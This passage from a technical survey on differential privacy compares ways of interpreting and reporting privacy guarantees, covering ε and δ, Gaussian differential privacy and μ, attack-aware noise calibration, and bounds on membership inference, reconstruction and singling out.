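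For positive δ, Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore assume that the data are drawn from the datasets the attacker considers possible, weighted by the attacker's beliefs. For n records, they prove that the two conclusions differ by at most e^(3ε) − 1 + 2√(nδ), except with probability at most 4√(nδ). The theorem requires δ to be smaller than about ε²/n, which is about one in a million for 10,000 patients and ε = 0.1. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the two conclusions differ by at most about 35 percentage points, except in at most 0.4% of outputs. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a tenth of 1/n, the theorem does not apply. Particular mechanisms may do better than this general result, but the common advice on δ is too lax on its own to justify reading ε as a limit on belief.

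### How many accusations are right

If an attacker's starting belief matches the true share of members among the candidates, the limit on belief also limits precision, the share of "member" verdicts that are right. Thudi and colleagues proved this for every possible attack when δ is zero. If ε = 2 and one candidate in a hundred is a member, precision cannot exceed 6.9%, so at least 93 of every 100 "member" verdicts are wrong.

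Low base rates are realistic where membership is sensitive. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example of an epidemic, where the members are patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city. They bound precision at a fixed false positive rate α, with γ non-members for every member:

precision ≤ (1 − f(α)) / (1 − f(α) + γα),

where f is the trade-off curve and 1 − f(α) is therefore the highest possible true positive rate. With ε = 5, δ = 10⁻⁵, a false positive rate of 1% and 100 non-members per member, the attacker's advantage can reach 0.98. Precision is still only about 50%, because the attacker who catches nearly every member also accuses about one non-member for each. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that advantage "grossly overestimates" the threat in such cases.

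The attack may cause harm even though it leaves the attacker uncertain. It raises the probability that an accused person is a member from 1% to 50%, and an employer or insurer might well act on that. A more selective attacker could do better, since the same formula allows a precision of about 60% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

With a positive δ, the ceiling on precision depends on how many members the attacker tries to catch. Rearranging the direct limit gives

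TPR / FPR ≤ e^ε · TPR / (TPR − δ).

If δ is 10⁻⁵ and the attack catches one member in a thousand, the ceiling is only 1% above e^ε. If it catches two in 100,000, the ceiling is twice e^ε, and if it catches one in 100,000 or fewer, there is no ceiling. Thudi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a tiny model trained for one step at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker who claims membership only when the model's single weight is extremely low can push precision as close to 100% as desired. The missing ceiling matters little in this example, because reaching 90% precision from even odds of membership requires an output that occurs less than once in 10¹⁷ runs.

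A trainer can also lower the base rate. Thudi and colleagues propose drawing the training set at random from a larger pool, so that an attacker who knows the whole pool still doesn't know which records the trainer used. This suits companies with more data than they need. But it hides only which records were drawn, so it doesn't help someone for whom being in the pool is already sensitive.

### Choosing epsilon from a tolerated risk

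An organisation that accepts the belief reading can decide how much risk it will tolerate and calculate ε from that. Laud and Pankova (2019), in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing*, do this for the increase in an attacker's probability of guessing correctly. They find that the increase is largest when the attacker's prior is somewhat below 50%. For membership guesses, their formula requires an ε of at most 0.40 to keep the increase under 10 percentage points for every prior. If the organisation could be sure that attackers start at 1%, an ε of 2.5 would be enough. Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, let an agency use such knowledge by stating the posterior risk it accepts at each level of prior risk.

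An earlier attempt shows how much the answer can depend on the data. Lee and Clifton (2011), in *How Much Is Enough?*, imagine a school with four students, who missed 1, 2, 3 and 10 days. One is on academic probation, and the school publishes the noisy average for the other three. An attacker who knows all four attendance records wants to find out who is missing from the average. Before publication each student is equally likely, at 25%, and the school wants to keep the attacker's belief in any candidate at or below one third. Lee and Clifton derive the rule

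ε ≤ (Δf/Δv) · ln((n − 1)ρ / (1 − ρ)).

Here n is the number of students and ρ is the tolerated probability. Δf is the sensitivity that sets the noise, and Δv is the largest gap between the averages the attacker considers possible. With Δf = 17/6 and Δv = 3, ε must be at most 0.38. At ε = 2, one plausible output would make the attacker 62% sure of the right student.

If the school publishes the median instead, an exact calculation gives an ε of up to 2.77 for the same risk, because the candidates fall into pairs with the same median, and no output can distinguish the two candidates in a pair. Lee and Clifton conclude that nobody can choose a suitable ε without knowing the query and the range of possible data. Their rule can also be stricter than necessary. For the students' average year of study, it requires ε ≤ 0.34, although 0.5 would keep the risk below one third.

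Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, replace the tolerated probability with money. Let E be the cost a person expects from privacy-related harm if the study goes ahead without their data. Taking part can multiply the probability of each harm by at most e^ε, so the expected cost rises by at most

(e^ε − 1) · E.

A study can pay each participant this amount as compensation. In one example from Hsu and colleagues, people fear that someone will publish their film ratings. The example values that harm at $2,500, based on damages under American law, and assumes it has a one in 10,000 chance of happening to someone who doesn't participate, so E is 25 cents. An analyst with $2 million wants to answer 10,000 questions about the data with an error of at most 20 percentage points. The analyst can do this by recruiting 870,000 people at ε = 2.3 and paying each about $2.20.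 At ε = 8, the same formula would require $745 per person, because the probability of publication could rise to almost 30%.

The method makes the choice of ε concrete and explains why one value can suit film ratings but not medical records. Much of the difficulty then lies in estimating E. Hsu and colleagues put E at about $255 for smokers who fear higher insurance premiums, since insurers may well find out that they smoke even without the survey. At that value, a $30,000 budget can't cover even a simple survey. An analyst who underestimates E will choose too large an ε. An expected cost can also be the same for a small chance of ruin as for a near-certain small loss.

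### The charge that a large epsilon guarantees nothing

Some critics accept the strict reading and conclude that much of what organisations call differential privacy does not deserve the name. In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020) focus mainly on companies that collect or release individual records. Publishing Anna's record is like answering a query whose result depends entirely on Anna, so a small ε requires enough noise to make the record useless. Companies avoid this by choosing a very large ε, but Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that the guarantee then "completely fades away".

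The same researchers, with Krishnamurty Muralidhar, extended the criticism to machine learning in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022). They see the same conflict, with model accuracy in place of useful records. They also object to treating successive pieces of data about one person as independent, since that hides how the privacy losses add up.

*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) reports that some uses have an ε above 50. An ε of 50 permits an increase in odds large enough to turn a suspicion of one in eight billion into near certainty. The paper also objects that most publishers with such parameters describe their data as protected without ever testing how much protection people actually get.

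Developers of differential privacy have voiced similar doubts. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes Dwork and colleagues, who wrote that reasoning about what the definition means "becomes unsound when ε is large" and that large values can permit "privacy theatre". *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) finds a substantial literature on choosing ε when values up to 1 give useful results, but far less on choosing larger values.

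The critics' most concrete support comes from Hsu and colleagues, who describe a mechanism that targets one person. If that person is in the data, it publishes their record with probability 99%, and otherwise it publishes a random one. With a million possible records, this satisfies differential privacy at ε = 14. With only 3,000 possible records, as there might be for a short survey, the same formula gives ε = 8. So a mechanism can have an ε that machine learning researchers consider reasonable and still publish somebody's answers almost every time.

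### Epsilon as an upper limit

Defenders of larger values reply that ε describes the worst output, on the worst pair of datasets, for an attacker who knows nearly everything. Most outputs may reveal much less. The Gaussian count has ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and multiplying the odds by e^4.4 would raise a 1% suspicion that Anna is in the data to 45%. If she is in the data, the typical published figure raises that suspicion to only 1.6%, and in 95% of runs it stays below 8%. Tighter analysis of the same mechanisms shows this gap, and known attacks on trained models are usually much less successful than a large ε permits.

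How far the actual leak falls below the limit set by ε depends on the mechanism. If Anna is in the data, the Laplace count at ε = 1 multiplies the odds by the full factor of e in half of all runs. Defenders also cannot assume that a gap between ε and observed attacks will last. Thudi and colleagues recount that an early comparison found such a gap for privately trained neural networks, and that later researchers closed it by giving the attacker more power.

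Some protection remains even at large ε, and critics overstate their case when they say none does. When δ is zero, no finite ε lets an attacker become completely certain, and at ε = 8 a suspicion of one in a million can rise only to 0.3%. Protection weakens continuously as ε grows, with no sudden change at ε = 1, where an attacker who starts at 50% can already reach 73%. How large ε can be before protection is too weak depends on what attackers already believe and what they could do with the answer.

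The defenders still concede the critics' main point in this reply. If a release at ε = 8 is safe, it is because of how the mechanism works, how common members are among the candidates, or how real attacks perform. The value of ε alone cannot show that the release is safe, because the mechanism that Hsu and colleagues describe can have the same ε.

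## View two: report the attacker's whole error curve

Part of the gap between what a large ε permits and what attackers achieve comes from publishing a single (ε, δ) pair. Gomez and colleagues argue that publishers can close that part without running attacks. For most mechanisms used in machine learning, software can now compute the lowest false negative rate any attacker could reach for each false positive rate. A long table of these rates is hard to read and compare, so they propose publishing one number, μ, which represents a curve of a particular shape, along with a check on how well that curve fits the computed one.

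### A guarantee stated as a curve

In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) made the trade-off curve the guarantee. A mechanism satisfies f-DP if its trade-off curve lies on or above a chosen function f for every pair of neighbouring datasets. The function f must be continuous, convex and non-increasing, and at a false positive rate of α it cannot exceed 1 − α, the curve for blind guessing. Ordinary (ε, δ) differential privacy is the case in which f is the bent line that forms the lower boundary of the privacy region.

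Dong and colleagues made the change partly to handle repeated releases. If several mechanisms each satisfy an (ε, δ) guarantee, the attacker's error curve against all of them together is generally not a line with a single bend, so no single (ε, δ) pair describes it exactly. They call the older definition "mis-parameterized" for this reason. In f-DP, two curves combine into a third without any loss.

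The curves can also show which of two mechanisms is more private. If mechanism A's curve lies on or above mechanism B's everywhere, then by a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell, random processing could turn B's output into A's. A therefore reveals nothing about which of the two datasets was used that B does not. If the curves cross, neither mechanism is more private overall, because each protects better against some attackers.

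Nobody has to carry out the attack. In *Rejoinder*, their reply to statisticians who had discussed their paper, Dong, Roth and Su (2021) describe the test as a "thought experiment" whose error rates can be calculated from the mechanism, however complex the algorithm. One of those discussants, Borja Balle, had urged practitioners to adopt Gaussian accounting for DP-SGD and later co-authored the proposal by Gomez and colleagues.

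### How a privacy profile becomes a curve

Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, illustrates the problem with a Gaussian mechanism that satisfies ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The hospital's patient count is such a mechanism if the noise has a standard deviation of about 2. The limits from all the other pairs in its privacy profile hold as well, so the true curve is the highest of the bent lines:

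f(α) = max over ε of max{0, 1 − δ(ε) − e^ε · α, e^−ε · (1 − δ(ε) − α)}.

Here δ(ε) is the smallest δ that the mechanism satisfies at that ε. The table applies four of the pairs to an attacker with a false positive rate of 10%.

| ε | δ | Highest true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00001 | 73.9% |
| 1 | 0.0068 | 27.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 21.7% |
| 0 | 0.197 | 29.7% |

The lowest limit applies, and no other pair gives one below 21.7%. An attacker who wrongly flags 10% of non-members can therefore catch at most 22% of members, although the published pair alone gives a limit of 74%. The limit on advantage falls from 0.76 to 0.20, the value of δ in the last row, because the smallest possible δ at ε = 0 equals the best attacker's advantage.

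A δ of 0.05 would normally be dangerously large because it allows a mechanism that publishes one record in twenty, but it is harmless here because the other pairs rule that mechanism out. The line for the pair with δ = 10⁻⁵ touches the true curve at a false positive rate of about one in 100,000, where the best attack identifies roughly nine in 100,000 members. A publisher who reports only this pair therefore gives an accurate limit for attackers who accept very few false positives, but a looser one for all the others.

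The conversion also works in reverse. For any ε, the matching δ is the maximum of 1 − f(α) − e^ε · α over all α. A privacy profile and a trade-off curve therefore contain the same information.

### One number for a whole curve

Dong and colleagues singled out one family of curves, which they called Gaussian differential privacy. Suppose an attacker receives one number drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, centred either at 0 or at μ, and has to decide which. A mechanism satisfies μ-GDP if telling whether Anna is in the data is at least as hard as that. The formula is

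f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For the Gaussian mechanism, μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and the formula is exact. The count with a standard deviation of 2 therefore has μ = 0.5. To keep false positives at 10%, the attacker must answer "member" only above 1.28. A draw from the curve centred at 0.5 exceeds 1.28 with probability 21.7%, the figure that the best pair gave.

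The joint μ of several releases is the square root of the sum of their squared μ values. Four counts at μ = 0.5 have a joint μ of 1, which corresponds to ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding up the four epsilons would give 8. Protection weakens faster with group size than with the number of releases, because μ is multiplied by k for a group of k people. One count at μ = 0.5 therefore gives a family of four patients only μ = 2.

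For mechanisms with a Gaussian curve, Gomez and colleagues convert common (ε, δ) pairs to μ as follows.

| ε | μ if δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ if δ = 10⁻⁶ | μ if δ = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 1.54 |

This explains the earlier example in which ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ was more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The first pair corresponds to μ = 1.26 and the second to μ = 1.31. Gaussian curves with different μ meet only at their endpoints, so the mechanism with the smaller μ is better against every attacker. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the first mechanism's ε is about 5.7.

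A second conversion gives the most that an attacker could achieve at each μ.

| μ | Advantage | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 5.6% | 20% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 14% | 37% | 76% |

The same curve also limits other attacks, with the attacker's baseline in place of the false positive rate.

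Which μ is small enough remains a matter of judgement. Dong and colleagues call 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 "basically non-private", since at 3 an attacker can keep both error rates down to 7%. Kulynych and Honkela instead start from existing conventions for ε and find the μ at which the highest ratio of true to false positive rates matches the ratio that a given ε allows when δ is zero. For ε = 1, that μ is 0.40 if the attacker wrongly flags 1% of non-members, but 0.23 if the attacker wrongly flags one in 100,000. They recommend dividing ε by 5 as a cautious general rule, or by 3 where unlikely outcomes can be ignored. Under the cautious rule, the traditional limit of ε ≤ 1 becomes μ ≤ 0.2, well below the 0.5 that Dong and colleagues call reasonably private.

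The two answers for ε = 1 differ because Gaussian noise does not cap an attacker's belief. At μ = 1, the ratio of true to false positive rates can reach 9 at a false positive rate of 1% and 55 at a rate of one in 100,000, and it keeps growing as the attacker becomes more selective. A highly selective attacker catches very few members, but if the starting odds are even and the attacker settles for catching one member in a hundred, 96% of the accusations can be right. That case still matters to someone who accepts the belief reading of ε.

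### Finding a valid μ for a trained model

DP-SGD is harder to analyse than a single noisy count because each step uses a random batch. Dong and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for privacy, which shows that under suitable conditions the combined curve of many small releases approaches a Gaussian one. Researchers then used the limiting curve to estimate μ for DP-SGD. But that curve is only an approximation for a finite number of steps, and later work showed that the estimate could overstate the protection.

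Gomez and colleagues avoid the approximation by starting from a numerical accountant. For each training step, the accountant takes two output distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as those from any neighbouring datasets. It tabulates the privacy loss separately for outputs produced with the target record and without it. Losses add up over steps, so the accountant can combine thousands of steps with a fast Fourier transform, a standard way to compute the distribution of a sum.

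The best possible attack answers "member" whenever the total loss exceeds some threshold. Each threshold τ gives one point on the curve:

- false positive rate = the probability that the loss exceeds τ without the record;
- false negative rate = the probability that the loss is at most τ with the record.

Straight lines join the points, since an attacker can toss a coin between two thresholds. If the points have false positive rates αᵢ and false negative rates βᵢ, the smallest valid μ is

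μ = max over i of {Φ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(βᵢ)}.

Each term is the distance between two bell curves whose trade-off curve passes through that point. Taking the largest distance puts the Gaussian curve on or below the computed one everywhere, so μ may overstate the leak but cannot understate it. Gomez and colleagues answer the common objection that GDP is only asymptotic by saying that this was true of the early methods of estimating μ but never of the definition. The last calculation takes microseconds, and their software is public.

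Gomez and colleagues measure the fit with a distance between curves that Georgios Kaissis and others had proposed, and call it regret. Regret is the smallest κ such that shifting the exact curve by κ both down and to the left puts it nowhere above the reported curve, so that f(α + κ) − κ ≤ f_reported(α) at every α. A reported curve with regret κ can misstate the attacker's advantage by at most 2κ. They suggest treating μ as a practically complete description if regret is below 1%, which keeps the error in advantage within two percentage points.

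Their main example is the CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier, with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Each training step used about a third of the 50,000 images, and the accountant's curve gives μ = 1.57. At a false positive rate of 10%, an attacker can identify at most 61% of members. Using only the (ε, δ) pair, the standard formula gives a limit of 99.97% (Gomez and colleagues report 99.95%). The regret is about 0.1% for μ and 21.7% for the pair. μ therefore describes this model more faithfully than ε describes the Laplace mechanism, for which the regret is 3.4%.

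A true positive rate of 61% is still high, so describing this model better does not make it safe. But the 61% figure is more useful to a regulator than a ceiling of 99.97%, which rules out almost nothing.

Regret measures absolute differences, so it can miss large relative errors at very low false positive rates, where the rates being compared are tiny. For μ = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.01%, the highest true positive rate is about 0.06%, so an error of one percentage point would be more than fifteen times the true positive rate. Gomez and colleagues address this with plots on logarithmic scales, where the Gaussian curves still follow the exact ones closely. Any remaining error overstates the risk, which is tolerable for a safety claim but less so for comparing two mechanisms.

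Their rule of thumb is that regret stays below 1% for any DP-SGD run with at least 400 steps and a noise parameter of at least 2, meaning noise at least twice the maximum length of a clipped gradient. The rule assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, and that every record enters each batch by an independent random draw. Training code often shuffles the data and works through it in order instead. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) studies a single shuffled pass in the f-DP framework. It proves that keeping the curve close to blind guessing requires a minimum amount of noise. In its experiments that much noise reduced accuracy significantly, so the more exact accounting doesn't remove the conflict between privacy and accuracy.

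### Choosing noise from a tolerated attack

A publisher can also use the curve before training to decide how much noise to add. The standard procedure is to fix δ, pick an ε, find the noise that satisfies the pair, and then translate the pair into attack rates. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for setting the noise directly from attack rates. The publisher states the highest true positive rate it will accept at a given false positive rate, and a program searches for the least noise that meets this limit. For DP-SGD with 10,000 steps, the search takes about a minute on an ordinary computer.

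Suppose the hospital will accept a true positive rate of at most 21.7% at 10% false positives. If it uses a single (ε, δ) pair with δ = 10⁻⁵ to guarantee this, it needs ε = 0.78, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 4.7. The full curve shows that a standard deviation of 2 is enough.

In simulations of DP-SGD, Kulynych and colleagues found that their direct method could meet the same limit on the attacker with as little as half the noise. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. For each model, they computed the attacker's highest true positive rate with both the direct method and the standard procedure. At the same stated risk, the direct method allowed a GPT-2 model that was 18.3 percentage points more accurate. The extra accuracy comes from correcting the standard procedure's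 overestimate of the risk. The new model has less noise and leaks more than the one the standard procedure would have chosen, but it stays within the publisher's limit.

A limit on advantage can still allow the most dangerous attacks. Kulynych and colleagues show that for a target advantage of 0.5, switching from the standard procedure to direct calibration can raise the true positive rate at 10% false positives by about 30 percentage points. For example, a mechanism that reveals the truth about Anna's membership half the time, and nothing otherwise, gives an attacker an advantage of exactly 0.5. An attacker who believes every revelation and flags a fifth of the remaining cases catches 60% of members at a false positive rate of 10%. For the same advantage, the standard procedure would have required ε = ln 3, which caps the true positive rate at about 30% at that false positive rate. The rise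 is smaller for Gaussian noise, but Kulynych and colleagues still recommend limiting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate instead of limiting advantage.

They do not settle which error rates a publisher should tolerate. Their experiments use false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, borrowed from the usual significance levels in science, and they do not know whether these rates would satisfy data protection law. A hospital with a million non-members in its region might reasonably worry about an attacker who wrongly flags far fewer than 1% of them.

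### Mechanisms that a bell curve fits badly

Randomised response is the clearest example of a mechanism that GDP describes poorly. Any mechanism with a given ε and δ = 0 satisfies GDP with μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)), which is about 1.35 for the coin-tossing survey at ε = ln 3. The Gaussian curve matches the true curve at its bend, where both error rates are 25%. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it allows a true positive rate of 4.1%, while the true maximum is 0.3%. In the case Gomez and colleagues plot, the regret is 5.8%, well above their threshold.

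For some other mechanisms, nobody has worked out a general curve. One is report-noisy-max, which adds noise to the scores of several options and publishes only the winner. It is a component of PATE, a family of methods for training private models. For two older techniques, smooth sensitivity and propose-test-release, the only known analyses use ε and δ.

Mechanisms that can fail outright, such as the one that publishes whole records with probability δ, have no finite μ because they allow some true positives at a false positive rate of zero, which a Gaussian curve does not. A single (ε, δ) pair with a positive δ doesn't rule out such failures, so it doesn't guarantee a finite μ. The conversion table above is therefore valid only when the mechanism is known to have a Gaussian curve. A finite μ is informative because it rules out these catastrophic failures. For mechanisms that can fail, Kulynych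 and colleagues advise going back to an (ε, δ) pair with the usual very small δ.

When GDP fits badly or does not apply, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of the privacy profile or the trade-off curve, together with ε at a fixed δ. Critics have asked whether μ and regret are another two-number system like ε and δ. Gomez and colleagues reply that a smaller μ is a stronger guarantee whatever the regret, while two values of ε are comparable only at the same δ. That is correct for guarantees, but the mechanism with the smaller μ does not necessarily leak less.

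### The objection from equal noise

*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two ways of protecting the same count. One adds Laplace noise and the other Gaussian noise, both with a variance of 2, so the published figures are equally accurate on average. The table gives the best attacker's true positive rate against each.

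| False positive rate | Laplace | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| 25% | 63.2% | 51.3% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 76.0% |

Laplace noise protects better than Gaussian noise against attackers who keep their false positive rate low, but worse against those who accept more false positives. The smallest valid μ is 1.03 for Laplace and 0.71 for Gaussian, so a reader who compares these numbers will think the Gaussian version is safer at every false positive rate. Reporting ε misleads in the opposite direction, because the Laplace version has ε = 1 with δ = 0 and the Gaussian version has ε = 4.5 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The error from μ is arguably worse, because it favours the wrong mechanism at the low false positive rates that most concern membership inference researchers.

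The regret test would have revealed the problem. Gomez and colleagues report a regret of 3.7% when μ describes this same Laplace mechanism, which is above their threshold and would lead to the fuller report. But they make the test optional, and the objection is a good reason to require it whenever someone compares different kinds of mechanism.

Terada and colleagues also complain that μ is not on the familiar scale of ε. They propose choosing a false positive rate and reporting the ε that would allow the same maximum true positive rate if δ were zero. This "operationally equivalent" value is the larger of ln(TPR/FPR) and ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)). For the Gaussian count with a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.78 at a false positive rate of 10% and 1.22 at 1%, compared with the ε of 2 that its publisher would normally report. Reporting the range of values over an interval of false positive rates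 makes it harder to pick a rate that makes ε look small.

The value ranks mechanisms correctly at the chosen false positive rate, but Terada and colleagues warn that a mechanism may not satisfy differential privacy at that ε. They also warn that combining releases requires the full curve or the original parameters. Publishing the true positive rate would convey the same information without giving ε a second meaning, but readers could no longer compare the value with existing guidance.

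A better summary of the curve also does not change what the publisher decided before computing it, including the privacy unit. Cyffers adds that researchers can make a privacy budget look small by pretraining on supposedly public data and counting only the later, private stage, even when the two datasets overlap. Gomez and colleagues reproduce results in which pretraining on ImageNet raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.4% to 96.7% at the same ε. If any of the private pictures were also in the public set, neither ε nor μ for the second stage would measure that exposure.

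## View three: measure reconstruction, attribute inference and singling out

Both previous views measure protection against someone who wants to know whether Anna's record is in the data. Often an attacker knows that already. A national census is meant to include every resident, so an attacker gains nothing by learning that Anna is in it, but her answers may still be private. Some researchers therefore state the guarantee in terms of the leak people fear, such as the recovery of a photograph, a diagnosis or a whole record.

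### When membership is no secret

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022) gives census and location data as examples of data whose contents are more sensitive than membership. Revealing that a phone is on a network is harmless, but revealing its location lets a stranger track the owner. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) adds the example of a social network where membership is public but some pictures are shared privately.

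A practical argument for this view is that an ε too large to rule out accurate membership inference can still make reconstruction unlikely. Guo, Karrer and colleagues cite an evaluation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in which practically every private training method needed ε of at least 2 for reasonable accuracy. At ε = 2, an attacker's guess about membership can be right 88% of the time. A whole record is harder to guess because it contains far more information than the single yes-or-no fact of membership. If the secret is a random nine-digit number, then at ε = 8 and δ = 0 an attacker may be right about membership 99.97% of the time, but the chance of guessing the number rises from one in a billion to at most three in a million.

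Balle and colleagues point out that preventing membership inference by a strong attacker also prevents accurate reconstruction, because anyone who can recover Anna's record can also tell which of two candidate records the mechanism used. But a mechanism can prevent accurate reconstruction without preventing membership inference. If membership is public, noise added to hide it reduces accuracy without protecting anything people want hidden.

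### Attacks as games with a baseline

Balle and colleagues define reconstruction robustness through a game. A strong attacker lacks one record, Z, which comes from a probability distribution called the prior. The prior represents what the attacker already knows about Z. After seeing the output, the attacker names a guess, and an error function ℓ measures how far the guess is from Z. The mechanism is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, whatever the other records are, every attack satisfies

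Pr[ℓ(Z, guess) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

The baseline, κ, comes from the best blind guess, z₀:

κ = max over z₀ of Pr[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η].

The error function determines what counts as a leak. If a training picture shows a car, the attacker may want only the four digits on its licence plate. An error function that compares pixels would give a good score to an attack that recovered the background. If the function compares only the plate digits, there are 10,000 possible answers and, if all are equally likely, the baseline is 1 in 10,000. Balle and colleagues call the choice of error function and threshold a policy question. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) warns that η and γ may be uninformative by themselves because they depend heavily on the data distribution and the error function.

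Attribute inference is the same game with a smaller target. The attacker may know most of Anna's record and has to guess one remaining attribute, so the baseline is the frequency of the commonest value among people like her. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, rescale the advantage so that perfect guessing always scores 1:

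(success − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

In the earlier example of a town where 40% of people have blood type O, an attack that is right 45% of the time scores 0.05/0.60, or about 8%.

Singling out, a term from European data protection law, requires a different game, which *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) defines precisely. The attacker names a predicate, a yes-or-no test that applies to any record, such as "vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch", and succeeds if exactly one record in the dataset passes. The attacker knows none of the n records, only the distribution from which they were drawn independently.

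Luck alone can achieve this. If a random person passes the test with probability w, called the predicate's weight, exactly one of n people passes with probability

n · w · (1 − w)^(n−1).

In a dataset of 365 people, "born on 15 March" matches exactly one person about 37% of the time, even if no data is released. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) concludes that a rule requiring singling out to be impossible would forbid even a mechanism that publishes nothing. The game therefore caps the weight of the predicate and compares the attacker's success with the baseline under that cap.

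Cohen and Nissim proved that the probability of success is at most n(e^ε · w + δ), where ε and δ are defined for replacing one record. With 1,000 records, a weight w of one in a million and ε = 1, the first term is 0.27%, compared with a baseline of 0.1%. A δ of 10⁻⁵ adds one percentage point, so in this case δ matters more than ε.

### How the bounds tightened

For mechanisms with δ = 0, Balle and colleagues proved that reconstruction succeeds with probability at most κ · e^ε. At ε = 8, an attacker after the licence plate could succeed at most 30% of the time. They also cite an older result for secrets with a fixed number of possible values. If n values are equally likely, it gives

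success ≤ e^ε / (n + e^ε − 1),

which lowers the limit for the plate to 23%. With n = 2, this is the accuracy ceiling for membership inference.

The limit falls quickly as the attacker's uncertainty grows. Balle and colleagues consider a record made of d numbers, where the attacker knows only that the record's length as a vector is at most 1. The chance of a close reconstruction then shrinks exponentially with d, even if ε grows too, as long as it grows more slowly than d. An image has thousands of dimensions, so under this assumption even a very large ε would be safe. But few real attackers know so little, because pictures of faces or cars resemble one another.

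Training with Gaussian noise has a positive δ, so Balle and colleagues also proved a bound using Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average of powers of the probability ratio instead of its maximum. For a Gaussian mechanism with parameter μ, it becomes

success ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − μ/√2)²),

as long as μ²/2 is below ln(1/κ).

Guo, Karrer and colleagues bounded the size of the attacker's error instead. For a single number that can vary over a range R, and an attacker whose estimates are right on average, the mean squared error is at least

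R² / (4(e^ε − 1)).

If the secret is an age between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, the typical error is at least about 20 years. That is useful protection, even though ε = 2 does little to hide membership. The bound covers only attackers whose estimates are right on average, and an attacker who shifts each estimate towards the average age may have a smaller error. The bound can also be very loose when the range is wide. A sharper version uses Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the output is to one particular record. The result differs from person to person and depends on the data, so the publisher has to keep it secret.

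The method of Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi limits how much information the output carries about a secret with M possible values. An attacker cannot guess well unless the output carries enough information, and a classic theorem, Fano's inequality, makes this exact. If all M values are equally likely and the output carries at most I units of information, the attacker's error rate t must satisfy

ln M − I ≤ h(t) + t · ln(M − 1),

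where h(t) = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t). For the licence plate and I = 1 (about 1.4 bits), success is at most 15.5%. The same amount of information would be more than enough to settle a yes-or-no question. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi conclude that an acceptable ε should grow with the number of possible values.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, made the next improvement by using the attacker's whole error curve. If a set of outputs has probability at most κ without the target's record, its probability with the record is at most 1 − f(κ), the highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of κ. They estimate this bound for DP-SGD by simulation. A program draws many outputs computed without the target, keeps the fraction κ that point most strongly to the target's presence, and calculates how probable those outputs are when the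 target is included.

The table compares three of these bounds for a Gaussian guarantee of μ = 1, which corresponds to ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Equally likely candidates | Baseline | From ε and δ | Rényi bound | Error curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | no useful limit | 52% | 39% |
| 100 | 1% | about 80% | 13% | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 0.8% | 0.44% | 0.33% |

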